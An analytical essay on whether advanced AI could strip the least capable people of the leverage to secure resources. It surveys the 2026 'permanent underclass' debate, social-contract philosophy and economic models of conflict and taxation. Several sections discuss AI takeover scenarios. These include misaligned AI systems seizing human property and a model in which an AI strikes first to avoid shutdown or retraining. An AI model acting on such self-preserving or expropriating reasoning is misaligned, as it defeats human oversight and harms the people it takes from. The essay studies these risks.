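# Whether advanced AI could leave the least capable people unable to secure resources

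## What the claim says

Most adults live by selling their work. Those who cannot work live on property, relatives, or state payments funded by other people's taxes. Advanced artificial intelligence, meaning systems that could do most human work as well as people and for less money, might disrupt all of these arrangements at once. Several writers, starting from different points, fear that the weakest people would then lose what power they have to resist force or economic pressure, and with it their ability to secure food, shelter and other necessities. The strongest version of the claim is that this loss of power is the central risk of AI.

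The claim has no standard version, but it contains three assertions, and someone can accept one without accepting all three. The first is that advanced AI *could* leave the least capable people unable to secure resources, the second is that it *probably would*, and the third is that this is *the central risk* from AI. The first requires only a scenario in which every step is possible. The second requires evidence that real states, firms and machines behave as the scenario describes. The third requires a comparison with the other risks from AI, since a harm can be likely and severe without being the worst.

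The blog essay *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* starts from the premise that AI can do all mental and physical work at least as well as humans, and more cheaply. The writer admits to having no proof of this, but argues that if it comes true, everyone will be disempowered. Even if that reasoning is sound, it supports "probably would" only for a reader who already thinks the premise is likely. Ranking this danger against others takes a further argument. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a 20,000-word essay warning that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). According to the summary in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Amodei covered disruption of the labour market and the concentration of wealth and power, but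 also systems that people struggle to control and lower barriers to serious harm. A reader can share his worry about the economy and still think something else on that list is worse.

### Four ways to secure resources

Securing resources means getting what one needs and keeping it. People do this through work, ownership, the support of others, or force, and AI might close each of these routes.

Work no longer provides an income if employers can rent a machine for less than it costs a person to live. Ownership no longer protects people if courts and police stop enforcing their titles, which allows expropriation, the taking of property without the owner's consent or full payment. It also can't help anyone who had no property when the wages stopped. Support ends if the people who pay for pensions, benefits and charity no longer have a reason to. Force stops working if machines do the policing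 and the fighting, because a crowd can no longer hope that soldiers will refuse to shoot.

The common element in the four is leverage, the ability to make others worse off by refusing, leaving or resisting. A person with little to sell may still have some. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers the AI industry, describes an example in *notes on AI, labor, and China* (2026). China has had high urban youth unemployment for years, for reasons other than AI, and Beijing regards jobs partly as a way to keep people off the streets. Sun writes that state firms and government offices are notoriously overstaffed, and that the government is reluctant to trim them because it needs social stability. Some of those employees, then, have an income more because the government doesn't want them idle than because anyone needs their work. The fear is that AI would remove the leverage people have from the threat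 of unrest, as well as the leverage they have from doing work that others need.

In a reply published with *Give AIs a stake in the future*, a critic argued that groups which lost all their economic power but kept their political power seem "rare or nonexistent", and pointed to the European aristocracy. If that pattern holds, people who expect to live on public support could lose it. Guive Assadi is more hopeful about people who own property. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he imagines humans who do no work and live entirely on returns from what they own, among capable AI systems that also own property. He thinks those systems would leave human property alone because seizing it might disrupt capital markets in general. His essay *The case for AI property rights* adds that once expropriation becomes normal, everyone has to fear being next. This would help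 the weak only if the rule that protects the strong from one another also covers them, and it would not help people who own nothing.

### Who the least capable are

"The least capable people" can generally mean those with the least ability to earn, bargain, organise or defend themselves, but writers on AI use this and similar descriptions for three quite different groups.

In the narrowest sense, the least capable people are those at the bottom of today's population, with little money, little schooling, poor health or no organisation behind them. A wider sense covers everyone who neither owns strong AI nor has the capital to rent it, including many people who now earn high salaries. In the widest sense, the group is all humans, compared with AI. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* goes through these groups in order. Workers lose their place first, then the shareholders who thought they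 had bought safety, and finally the presidents and generals.

It matters which group a piece of evidence is about. A study of how redundant programmers find new jobs says little about people who never had much to offer an employer, and the history of poor people under rich governments may say little about humans who face machines far more intelligent than themselves. Sun ran into the confusion after she wrote about the fears of well-paid engineers. One of the two commonest responses on Instagram, she told the professor Rory Truex in the interview *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?* (2026), was that America already has an underclass and that the tech workers were only now discovering they might join it. (The other was to fetch the pitchforks.)

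### Two kinds of coercion and three coercers

Physical coercion means using violence, confinement or the threat of either to make people comply or give things up. Economic coercion means doing so by imposing taxes, debts or fines, evicting people, or withholding necessities.

John Wentworth makes a similar distinction in *Three Notions of "Power"*. He separates dominance, which shows in who backs down to whom, from bargaining power, the ability to get things from others in trade. Having one does not guarantee having the other. Foreign envoys brought gifts to Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, and made a show of submission, but he often sent them home with gifts worth more. Wentworth regards dominance as a crude trick that evolved for avoiding harmful fights, and he doubts that highly capable AI systems would rely on it much. A commenter replied that this was backwards, because dominance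 underlies defence, law, taxes and public spending, and so would stay crucial among more intelligent agents too.

The commenter seems to be right, at least about taxes. Someone who ignores a tax bill gets a fine, someone who ignores the fine may lose their house, and if they refuse to leave, the police come. Much economic coercion ultimately relies on physical coercion. Coercing people by withholding something is a partial exception, since an employer who stops hiring, for example, needs force only to protect what the firm already owns.

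People resist economic pressure and armed force in different ways. They can resist an employer or a landlord by striking, moving away or taking their business elsewhere, but these work only if the other side wants their labour or money. To resist soldiers, they need numbers, weapons, allies or some reluctance among the soldiers. AI that replaced only office workers would mainly weaken economic resistance, while AI that also replaced the army would weaken both kinds.

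Three kinds of coercer are in question: states, the owners of AI, and AI systems themselves.

*No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* uses a wartime example to show how a state might seize private wealth. The government wants to requisition planes and factories, the shareholders sue, and the government arrests them and takes their shares. Today, a government that did this would frighten off the people whose work creates the wealth. If obedient machines did all the work, they would keep working after the seizure, so the government would no longer have that reason for restraint.

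Sun's interview with Truex includes an example involving owners. A contact told her of chief executives who were replacing staff with AI and had started with contract workers overseas because that would cause less of a backlash. The example shows how workers with less leverage can be the first to lose their jobs, but it is an anonymous, secondhand report and not evidence of how common the practice is.

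The same blog essay imagines how AI systems could become the coercers without rebelling. Rival states hand more and more military decisions to machines because human commanders, who need sleep, are the slowest part of the chain. Eventually, humans choose from options the machines have drawn up and are in no position to refuse. In other versions, a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend, takes resources from people who happen to be in its way.

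### Why taxation cuts both ways

Taxation is on the list of coercive tools, and taxing the weak takes away resources they need. But the weak also depend on taxation, because taxes on the strong can pay to support them.

Suppose a country has 100 people. Ten own the AI firms and receive 1,000 units a year each. The other ninety earn 20 each from odd jobs and need 30 to live. A 25 percent tax on the ninety would leave them with 15 each, half of what they need. Without the tax, they would still be 10 short. Covering that gap for all ninety would take 900 units, only 9 percent of the owners' combined income of 10,000. But if the owners hid or moved more than 91 percent of their income out of the government's reach, it could not raise enough even by taking all the rest.

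A weak person can end up without resources if the state taxes her too much, cannot tax the powerful, or taxes the powerful but keeps the proceeds.

*No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* explains who would buy things in a country without jobs. The government taxes all economic activity and pays out the money as welfare, the unemployed spend it on food and rent, and AI-run farms and shops supply them. The accounts balance, but the essay leaves open why the government would keep paying. The government it describes is strong enough to lock up billionaires and tax the owners of AI against their will, so ninety people with odd jobs would find it hard to resist. Much of the disagreement over the claim is about whether anything could make such a government keep paying.

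### The "permanent underclass" debate of 2026

The worry became widely known in 2026 as the "permanent underclass". The listing for Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026) credits the phrase to a few online essays, including Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel's on capital in the twenty-second century, and notes that poor people are not the ones spreading it. That spring, Jasmine Sun published an essay about it in the New York Times after more than fifty interviews with researchers, economists and policy people.

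Sun reported that many AI builders believe people have little time left to get rich. They expect machines to then replace human labour altogether, leaving everyone in the class they occupy at that point. Owners of capital would rent superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all mental tasks), while everyone else would live on welfare or do the most menial physical jobs. Sun did not endorse this view. She told Truex that she was describing a belief and that the phrase is in many ways "a meme and a hyperbole", and her essay acknowledged that most economists and AI experts do not expect the extreme scenario. But she took seriously that the vast majority of people she knew in the industry expected AI, by default, to increase inequality and reduce mobility.

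By the middle of 2026, coding agents had taken over many tasks of junior engineers, which helps to explain who was worried. These programs write and test software with little supervision. As Sun pointed out to Truex, code is unusually easy to automate because examples are plentiful, everything relevant is on the computer, and anyone can check whether the program runs. People who have only worked in software may therefore overestimate how soon AI will take over other jobs.

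In May the conservative magazine City Journal replied with *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* (2026), which starts from an older sense of the word. In the 1980s "underclass" meant poor people who lived on benefits although they could work, and whom commentators associated with crime, drug use and early pregnancy. The writer argues that automation will not create a permanent underclass, because human wants are infinite and workers freed from one task will find another. The writer adds that the workers most exposed to AI are also highly skilled and can switch jobs quickly. On this view, the danger is that a basic income funded by taxes on AI would discourage work and so create the class it was meant to prevent. As evidence the writer cites randomised trials in which unconditional cash reduced work slightly, and larger American programmes, such as the public health insurance scheme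 Medicaid, which had larger effects.

This evidence comes from places where the recipients could have found a job, so it is of little use for judging a country where no job would pay them enough to live on. The case against the claim therefore depends on the prediction that jobs they can live on will continue to exist. The two sides also have different harms in mind, since City Journal describes an underclass that has an income but has lost the habit of work, while Sun describes one that has lost its bargaining position.

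Sun answered the optimists in her newsletter, though she did not name City Journal. Some venture capitalists argue that cheaper products always mean more demand. She replied that more demand for products need not mean more demand for people if AI learns new tasks faster than workers can retrain. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested building AI that assists workers rather than replacing them, but Sun doubts that a company can choose. The same image generator that helps a senior designer sketch ideas also removes the need for the junior who used to draw the blog illustrations. Some optimists also hope that people will pay extra for human company and care. Sun responded that when her own therapist doubled the hourly rate, she stopped going and talked to Anthropic's chatbot Claude instead.

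Her own forecast, which she holds with "a soft ~50%" confidence, is milder than the phrase that made her essay famous. She expects no mass loss of jobs, because most work is much harder to automate than software. But she expects layoffs and hiring freezes in some office occupations, which would hit new graduates and older workers hardest, and a widening wealth gap that leaves ordinary people with less political leverage. On that forecast, the least capable could lose ground even without mass job loss.

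One viral blog post urged readers to escape the underclass by learning to automate their own workflows. The Argument, an online magazine, dismissed this advice, arguing that the tools change too fast for a head start to last and that anyone who is worried should go into politics. Going into politics is sensible as long as political pressure from ordinary people still works, but the claim raises doubt about whether it will.

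## Philosophical arguments about strength and rights

The worry that the strong will stop respecting people they neither need nor fear is much older than AI. Some philosophers have held that rights come from a rough balance of strength, which would mean that people who can neither hurt nor help anyone have no rights. Their critics answer that justice matters most for those people. Some writers on AI instead expect the strong to leave the property of the weak alone out of self-interest, because doing so keeps their own property safe.

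### Rights as a truce

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), asked how people would live without a government. Some people are physically stronger than others, but "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. Since anyone can hope to take what others have, everyone has reason to strike first, and nobody can farm or trade in safety. The strong suffer from this too, so they give up their freedom to take whatever they like, provided that everyone else does the same, and accept a ruler who punishes anyone who breaks the agreement.

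In *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that even a strong man has reason to join the social contract, because someone weaker could kill him in his sleep. Hobbes recognized that without this threat, the strong man would have no reason to join. In a later chapter, he traces God's right to rule to irresistible power and adds that a man with such power would have had no reason to wait for anyone's consent. No man has ever had it, but a state with loyal machine soldiers might come close, because machine guards are hard to bribe or poison and constant surveillance makes it hard for opponents to form an alliance.

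A century later David Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), held that justice exists only because it is useful to society. To show this he imagined conditions in which property rules would do no good. If nature gave everyone more than the greediest person could want, nobody would bother to divide things into mine and yours. (Optimists about AI sometimes hope for such abundance, but the machines that produced it would have owners, and nature does not.)

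Another of Hume's cases closely resembles the claim about AI. He imagined humans living among creatures who could reason, but who were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist, or make anyone feel their resentment, however badly humans provoked them. He concluded that humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not restrain us, and that they could own nothing. They would have to hand over anything we wanted. He thought this plainly described the relation between humans and animals. He also wrote that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position and to throw off all restraint, so he knew that the strong can be too quick to decide that the weak don't count.

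The American economist James Buchanan treated the truce as a bargain with a definite starting point. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975) he imagined people without law who divide their effort between making goods, stealing them and guarding them. At some point nobody gains by changing the mix, and he called what each person then holds the "natural distribution". Everyone could do better by fighting less, so they negotiate. According to Econlib, an online economics library, the resulting contract contains a promise not to prey on one another, a definition of rights, limits on the state that enforces them, and rules for deciding together what else the state should provide. The contract needs unanimous consent, but this gives the weak little protection, because people who would have very little without a contract will accept very unfavourable terms to get one.

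Buchanan wrote that the contract might resemble slavery, with the weak working for the strong and keeping a little more than they could have held on to in anarchy. If the differences between them were large enough, the strong might be able to eliminate the weak. *Something Troubling in James Buchanan's Theory* (Lemieux, 2014) quotes a passage in which some people may have to hand over goods before others will accept limits on their own behaviour. This looks more generous, but people receive the goods in return for giving up a threat.

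The contract does not hold for ever, either. In the chapter *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, Buchanan argued that the rights people will widely accept depend on their "renegotiation expectations", roughly what they think they could get if everyone bargained afresh. He also argued that the terms depend on real or perceived differences between people. Most citizens acquired their present rights when their labour and capacity for unrest mattered a lot. If AI made both worthless, the strong could expect better terms from a new contract.

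In a simple example of Buchanan's bargain, Ana and Ben can produce 130 units if they cooperate, or 50 each if they work alone and undisturbed. But Ana fights better, so in anarchy she ends up with 60 and Ben with 10, and the fighting wastes the other 30. The bargain starts from 60 and 10. Peace and cooperation add 60, and if they split that equally, Ana gets 90 and Ben gets 40.

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that Ben would have no reason to keep to such a deal. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he described masters who offer to put away their whips if their slaves go on serving them voluntarily. Once the whips are gone, the former slaves have no reason to serve. Gauthier therefore started the bargain from what each person would have if nobody had gained by making others worse off, which for Ana and Ben is 50 each. He then measured each side's concession as a share of the most that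 side could have gained, and chose the bargain that made the largest such share as small as possible. With money, which is easy to divide, this means splitting the gain equally, so the 30 that cooperation adds leaves Ana and Ben with 65 each.

If Carl, who can neither work nor fight, takes Ben's place, he has nothing in anarchy and nothing if Ana leaves him in peace, and cooperating with him adds nothing. Both Buchanan's bargain and Gauthier's therefore give him nothing. Ben did better under Gauthier because Ana needed his willing work, but Carl has none to offer. Gauthier accepted this result, writing that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Inheriting a field wouldn't protect Carl either, because in Gauthier's theory the ban on gaining at other people's expense makes sense only among people who expect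 to cooperate.

Carole Pateman objected in *The Sexual Contract* (1988) that Buchanan's theory justifies the rule of the strong over the weak. This is a serious objection if the theory is about what people deserve, but the theory might still hold as an account of what people can bargain for. On that reading, it predicts that someone in Carl's position could bargain for very little.

### What the strong owe the weak

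John Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". He asked what rules people would choose from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own wealth, talents or strength. Rawls argued that because anyone might turn out to be at the bottom, they would secure basic liberties for all and allow economic inequality only where it benefits the worst off. But he adopted Hume's idea that questions of justice arise among people of roughly similar powers, and he assumed that everyone in his society could cooperate normally throughout their lives, leaving severe disability for later.

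Brian Barry thought that Rawls had mixed two incompatible ideas, justice as mutual advantage and justice as impartiality. Barry's *Theories of Justice* (1989) and *Justice as Impartiality* (1995) defend impartiality. On his account, a rule is just if nobody could reasonably reject it, and bargaining power does not affect what is reasonable. Carl could reasonably reject a rule that let him starve beside people with plenty to spare.

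In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum used disability to criticize the social contract tradition. She argued that its theorists treat the people who make the rules and the people the rules are for as the same group, so bargainers seeking mutual benefit design a society for themselves. Once the two groups are separated, someone who could never take part in the bargaining can still have a full claim under the rules. Nussbaum proposed a list of basic capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings, that a society owes each person up to a minimum level, whether or not the person produces anything.

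Robert Goodin went further and made weakness itself the source of the duty. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), he argued that special duties arise because other people's welfare depends on what we do, rather than from our promises or choices, as many people think. On his account, this is why parents owe so much to a child, and the same reason applies to strangers whose welfare depends on us. Carl's helplessness would therefore give Ana a reason to respect him, rather than remove one as it does for Hobbes. If a few owners of AI came to control most of the food supply, Goodin's principle would give them very large duties to everyone else.

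These replies seem to give a better account of what people deserve than the theories they attack. Few people believe that someone who becomes paralysed loses the right not to be robbed. But none of the replies gives Ana a reason to comply if she doesn't care about justice. Hume already held that humans would owe his weak creatures gentle treatment, but nobody in his example could make the humans provide it.

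Moral beliefs affect what people get because voters, judges and soldiers act on them. Replacing soldiers and officials with machines would weaken that protection, unless developers built machines with moral scruples. Guive Assadi writes in *The case for AI property rights* that most leading models seem to have values much closer to his own than the average human's values are. That impression is based on how the models talk, which is little evidence of how they would act if nobody could stop them.

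### The fear of being next

Assadi asks why the other forty-nine American states don't seize the wealth of Alaska, which comes to roughly $1 trillion without federal property. They could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Part of the reason is that other Americans care about Alaskans. But he thinks the biggest reason is that total expropriation would destroy trust in everyone's property, and people who expect to lose what they have stop working and investing. He points to Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned the peasants' crops. The economy collapsed, and within a few years Lenin retreated from abolishing property.

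In game theory, a focal point is a solution that people settle on because each expects the others to. Assadi thinks that existing property titles work this way, and that this doesn't require affection, equal strength or even trade between the parties. If he is right, an owner in Carl's position is safe after all. Ana would leave his field alone because she has a field too and doesn't want to live among people who take fields.

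How much protection this gives depends on how likely a seizure is to spread. Suppose that a hundred AI systems hold 90 percent of the world's wealth in equal shares, and that humans, who can no longer defend themselves, hold the other 10 percent. If the systems seize the humans' share and divide it equally, each goes from 0.9 percent of the total to 1 percent. But suppose the seizure also creates some chance that each system later loses everything. For a system that cares only about its average result, seizing is worthwhile if that chance is below 10 percent. The break-even chance always equals the humans' share, so it would be 1 percent if humans held 1 percent of the total, and 90 percent if they held 90 percent.

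This leaves out the fact that seizing property reduces output, which makes restraint more attractive. It still suggests that small owners would be fairly safe among large ones, since their property is hardly worth the trouble of taking. Humans would be in danger if they still owned most things after losing the ability to defend them.

Many pensioners and disabled people do no paid work and couldn't defend their homes by force, yet nobody proposes to take their houses. Self-interest and family ties help protect them, alongside respect for property rights. Young workers expect to grow old and would rather not set a precedent, and families care about their members. Nazi Germany murdered disabled people on a large scale, and protests by relatives and churches contributed to the official halt of the programme in 1941, although the killing continued less openly. If ageing and kinship account for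 most of the protection, we can learn little from pensioners about how a machine that doesn't age and has no family would behave.

The argument also applies only weakly to people who live on state benefits, because a government can cut benefits by an ordinary vote without making property owners fear that they will lose their property.

### Leaving the weak outside the circle

The strong could instead protect one another's property and nobody else's. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the web supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). If you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you would not conclude that he was a thief and refuse to do business with him. Humans have elaborate systems of property, but those systems did not protect the dodo. Two AI systems could likewise agree to respect each other's property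 while treating human property as free to take, and neither would have reason to think less of the other.

If Anyone Builds It also gives the example of a city whose founders put mice in power. By law, the mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions by running across a board with options written on it. If Anyone Builds It predicts that this arrangement would not last, but does not predict when it would end or what would replace it. According to the book, AI systems would feel about a world in which slow, weak humans owned nearly everything as people would feel about the city run by mice.

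Assadi answers the animal comparison by arguing, following the researcher Katja Grace, that we don't trade with ants mainly because we can't talk to them. Ants could clean our pipes if we could explain the job, and AI systems can talk to humans. He also argues that among humans, big differences in ability don't usually lead the stronger party to seize the weaker one's property. Amazon, for example, coordinates hundreds of thousands of people but doesn't take the cart of a man who works alone selling ice cream on the beach.

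But the ice cream man lives under the same courts and police as Amazon's shareholders, so the example assumes that he already has legal protection. Humans today are in a similar position, which is the best reason to doubt the comparison with hens. No legal system ever treated hens as owners, so humans never had to take property rights away from them. Taking those rights from a group that already has titles, contracts and bank accounts means breaking promises, and everyone else who relies on such promises would see it happen.

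Strong groups have nevertheless drawn lines that deny or limit other people's property rights. Slave law turned some people into other people's property. Under coverture, a rule of English and American law, a woman's property largely passed into her husband's control when she married. Neither rule destroyed property rights among the people who benefited, partly because husbands did not expect to become subject to the restrictions on wives. When a line is visible and nobody crosses it by accident, the strong can take from people on one side without worrying much about the security of property on the other.

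This affects the three coercers differently. A state that wants to rob poor citizens has no obvious line at which to stop. If it takes the homes of everyone worth less than $50,000, people worth $60,000 will worry that they are next. Race, religion and citizenship make clearer lines, so a poor person who belongs to a despised minority is less safe than one who is merely poor. Owners of AI who want to take other people's property face the same difficulty as the state. AI systems that wanted to take human property would not, because the line between humans and AI systems is very clear.

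Assadi doubts that the line between humans and AIs would be the one that mattered. He expects many kinds of AI system to join companies and institutions alongside humans, so a conflict would more naturally be between mixed groups. In his view, denying rights to AI systems could make the human–AI line more important, just as slavery made the line between slaves and free people more important when slaves revolted and killed free people indiscriminately. He also tells the story of Martin Niemöller, the German pastor who at first supported Hitler but turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. In Niemöller's case, the line between those who were safe and those who were targeted moved, which supports the fear of being next. But many German owners who kept quiet kept their property, and some bought their Jewish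 neighbours' property cheaply.

AI systems might fear becoming weak, since newer systems could make them obsolete, much as young workers replace old ones. An AI system that expects to fall behind has reason to support a rule that protects those who have fallen behind, and that rule could also protect humans. But the rule might cover only obsolete machines, and a system that cares only about its goal may not mind being replaced by a successor with the same goal.

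How well the strong can read one another's intentions also matters. Taking from the weak is a bad sign about a person's character because we can't see intentions and have to infer them from actions. If Anyone Builds It describes AI systems that inspect each other's minds, or that jointly build a third system both trust. They could then check whether a partner that robs humans would also rob them. Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one party could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer. Present systems support his point about opacity, but neither side has much evidence about whether future engineering will change this.

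Both sides agree that the fear of being next requires more than one strong party. A system that could defeat everybody else alone would have nobody to fear. *If Anyone Builds It* treats whether one system will dominate as "a hard call". Assadi puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, the usual route to such a system, at 5 to 10 percent. He starts from a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth that depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress speeds itself up if that number is above one and fizzles out if it is below. For recent AI, he thinks the odds of a number above one are about even, but recent progress also used growing supplies of chips and data, which a sudden explosion would not have. He calls the underlying estimates extremely noisy, so the 5 to 10 percent is a personal judgement. He also concedes that British settlers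 in Tasmania probably did gain by taking everything, and thinks that a powerful society of AI systems that met humans as suddenly might do the same.

The strong may not need to break the rules to take land from the weak. Suppose AI systems could vote and earned far more from each hectare of land than any human could. They could pass a 5 percent annual tax on land value that applied equally to everyone. A retired woman whose land returned 3 percent a year would have to sell some of it every year to pay the tax, and after about 34 years she would have half of it left. Owners whose land earned more than the tax would not take her loss as a sign that they would lose their land next.

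### Making peace pay

If humans can't count on AI systems to respect their rights, being worth trading with might give those systems a reason to. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Virginia Law Review, 2026) proposes giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Corporations already have these rights. The proposal is for misaligned systems that are too strong for humans to control reliably but not strong enough to attack humans without risk.

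Under current law, an AI system is property. A company that finds its system pursuing the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, which gives the system a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict with the payoffs below, with the AI's payoff listed first.

| | Humans attack | Humans keep the peace |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI keeps the peace** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

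In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans and an AI face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. Giving the AI a right not to be switched off doesn't reliably help, because whatever the AI gains from it comes out of what humans could have extracted. Salib and Goldstein find numbers for which the right works, but if the gain from a one-sided attack drops from 5,000 to 3,999, no version of it can satisfy both sides. The AI would also suspect that humans would take the right away later.

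Trade makes both sides better off. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. In the model, each exchange earns both sides 3 units. An attack earns 5,000 but ends the game, while trade can continue, and after 1,667 exchanges each side's total passes 5,000. The paper presents these numbers strictly as illustrations. It also cites real cases where trade has gone with peace, such as Indian cities with a history of commerce between Hindus and Muslims, which have less religious violence today.

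The model leaves out impatience, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just raise the number of exchanges needed. That is true only for very patient traders. If a party values next period's income at a fraction *d* of this period's (its discount factor), an endless series of 3s is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, a party that valued next year's income at less than about 80 percent of this year's would do better to attack, however long the trade could last. Bigger gains from each exchange would lower the patience required. Even patient traders need trust, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack first.

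Peace also doesn't guarantee the weaker side very much. In another of the article's examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning, so each expects 40 percent from fighting and prefers a deal that gives it more. If the AI would instead win 99 times out of 100 and war would destroy only 5 percent, the AI expects about 94 percent from fighting and humans expect about 1 percent. Any deal that leaves humans between 1 and 6 percent is then better than war for both sides. As in Buchanan's bargain, the terms depend on how well the stronger side would do in a fight. Whether humans could live on 1 percent would depend on the total amount of resources.

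Once humans have sold the resources that AI systems want, they have only their labour left to trade. Salib and Goldstein think that labour might stay valuable even if AI did everything better. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour still saves money by paying an accountant $300, because the half hour is worth $500 to her. An AI short of computer chips might hire humans to maintain its machines, since human labour doesn't use up chips. But if it were short of energy, which humans also need, its best move would be to take the power stations and let humans "starve in the dark".

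Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails if humans have nothing to offer, or if an AI is so powerful that it could conquer humans with almost no losses or effort. In a footnote they mention a possible extension, a "dead hand" system that would destroy resources valuable to AI if AI took over. This would restore humans' ability to hurt the strong, which is the starting point of Hobbes's argument. Assadi thinks that property rights for AI could protect humans even after their labour had lost its value, because AI systems would then have property of their own to lose. His argument therefore depends on AI systems upholding human property rights to protect their own, while Salib and Goldstein's depends on humans remaining useful.

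Their model also treats humanity as a single player, so it can't show who gets the proceeds of trade. A technician who repairs servers has something to sell to an AI, but a woman with advanced dementia doesn't. She would still depend on relatives and taxpayers even if humans and machines were at peace.

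## Economic models of taking and taxing

Salib and Goldstein assumed the odds of a war between humans and AI, then asked which peace terms each side would accept. Other economists have modeled what determines such odds, and how much a winner takes if the losers keep working afterwards. In several of these models, a party strong enough to take everything often does better by leaving people a good part of what they make. This hopeful result rests on the assumption that the weak make something the strong want, which advanced AI puts in doubt.

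### How strength becomes a share

A contest function turns two sides' strength into shares of a prize. If the sides have strengths *a* and *b*, a common version gives the first side

p = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

where *m* measures how decisive strength is. Suppose the weak side has a strength of 1 and the strong side 100. At m = 1 the weak side gets 1/101, or about 1 percent. At m = 2 it gets 1/10,001, about 0.01 percent. If strength mattered less, with m at 0.5, it would get 9 percent. Nobody knows the right value for a conflict between people and AI systems, so the formula can't predict how one would end.

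The result *p* can mean either a share of the prize or the chance of winning all of it. The difference matters a lot to poor people because 1 percent of a very rich economy might feed them all, while a 1 percent chance of winning everything leaves them with nothing 99 times out of 100.

Strength is partly a choice, because each side decides how much to put into fighting. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that poorer contenders have reason to fight harder and therefore often improve their position relative to richer ones. He thought this helped explain why politics moves income from rich to poor. Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, writes out the model as equations. Each side divides a fixed stock of resources between producing and fighting. The two sides' output forms a joint income, which a contest function divides between them.

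Suppose one side has 60 units of resources and the other has 40, each unit spent on production makes one unit of income, and m = 1. Each side then does best by spending 25 units on fighting. Together they produce 50 units of income and get 25 each. The poorer side ends up with less than the 40 it could have made in peace, but with as much as the richer side. A side with few resources gains more by fighting for a larger share of the total income than by producing a little more itself.

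The effect can hold even when the two sides start out very unequal. If one side has 99 units and the other has 1, the poor side puts its whole unit into fighting, and the rich side does best by putting in 9. The remaining 90 units become income, and the poor side gets a tenth of it despite starting with 1 percent of the resources.

Hirshleifer's paradox fails once conflict is decisive enough. In this example, the poor side's share drops to about 3 percent at m = 2, and at m = 4 it is below the 1 percent it started with. The paradox can also fail if the rich side has better weapons. The example assumes that a unit of spending buys both sides the same fighting strength. If each unit the rich side spends counts for a hundred times as much, it needs to spend only about one unit even at m = 1, and the poor side gets 1 percent. The poor do well in the original model because fighting them takes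 a lot of resources, and machine soldiers could greatly reduce the amount needed.

Losing once may also make it harder to win later. *Fighting against the odds* (Mehlum and Moene, 2005) studies struggles in which the winner gains control of the army and the police, and therefore an advantage in the next struggle. Because more is at stake, fighting may become more intense as the sides become more unequal, which is the opposite of what single-round models conclude. If control of AI gave its holder a similar lasting advantage, poor people's best chance of resisting would come early.

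### Why a settled bandit takes less

Contest models describe who gets what today. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson asked what a winner does if he plans to stay. He got his answer from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s, who taxed people heavily but also suppressed bandits and defeated the army of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Although Feng stole from the people in his territory every year, most of them apparently preferred him to the bandits.

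A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, because the next bandit would take it. His victims learn to produce very little. A bandit who holds a territory and keeps other thieves out can come back for more, so he takes only part of people's income and leaves them a reason to work. He also forbids others to kill or maim his taxpayers. Olson called such a ruler's stake in other people's output an encompassing interest. He compared the ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, and not to a wolf. (A rancher doesn't keep cattle that cost more than they bring in, which matters below.)

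McGuire and Olson (1996) put the argument in mathematical form in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*. In an invented example, an economy produces 100 units without taxes, and output falls to 100(1 − *t*) at a tax rate *t* because people work less when they keep less. The ruler collects 100*t*(1 − *t*). A 20 percent tax brings in 16 units, and so does an 80 percent tax, because output has fallen to 20 units. The most he can collect is 25 units, at a rate of 50 percent, when the economy produces 50 units and his subjects keep the other 25.

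A ruling group that also earns money in the market takes less, since high taxes shrink its own earnings. If it earns a fraction *F* of all market income, its total income is its tax revenue plus its share of what remains after tax, or 100(1 − *t*)(*t* + *F*(1 − *t*)). That total is highest when *t* = (1 − 2*F*)/(2 − 2*F*).

| Rulers' share of market income | Tax rate they choose | Total output | Left for everyone else |
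|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| One quarter | 33% | 67 | 33 |
| One half | 0% | 100 | 50 |

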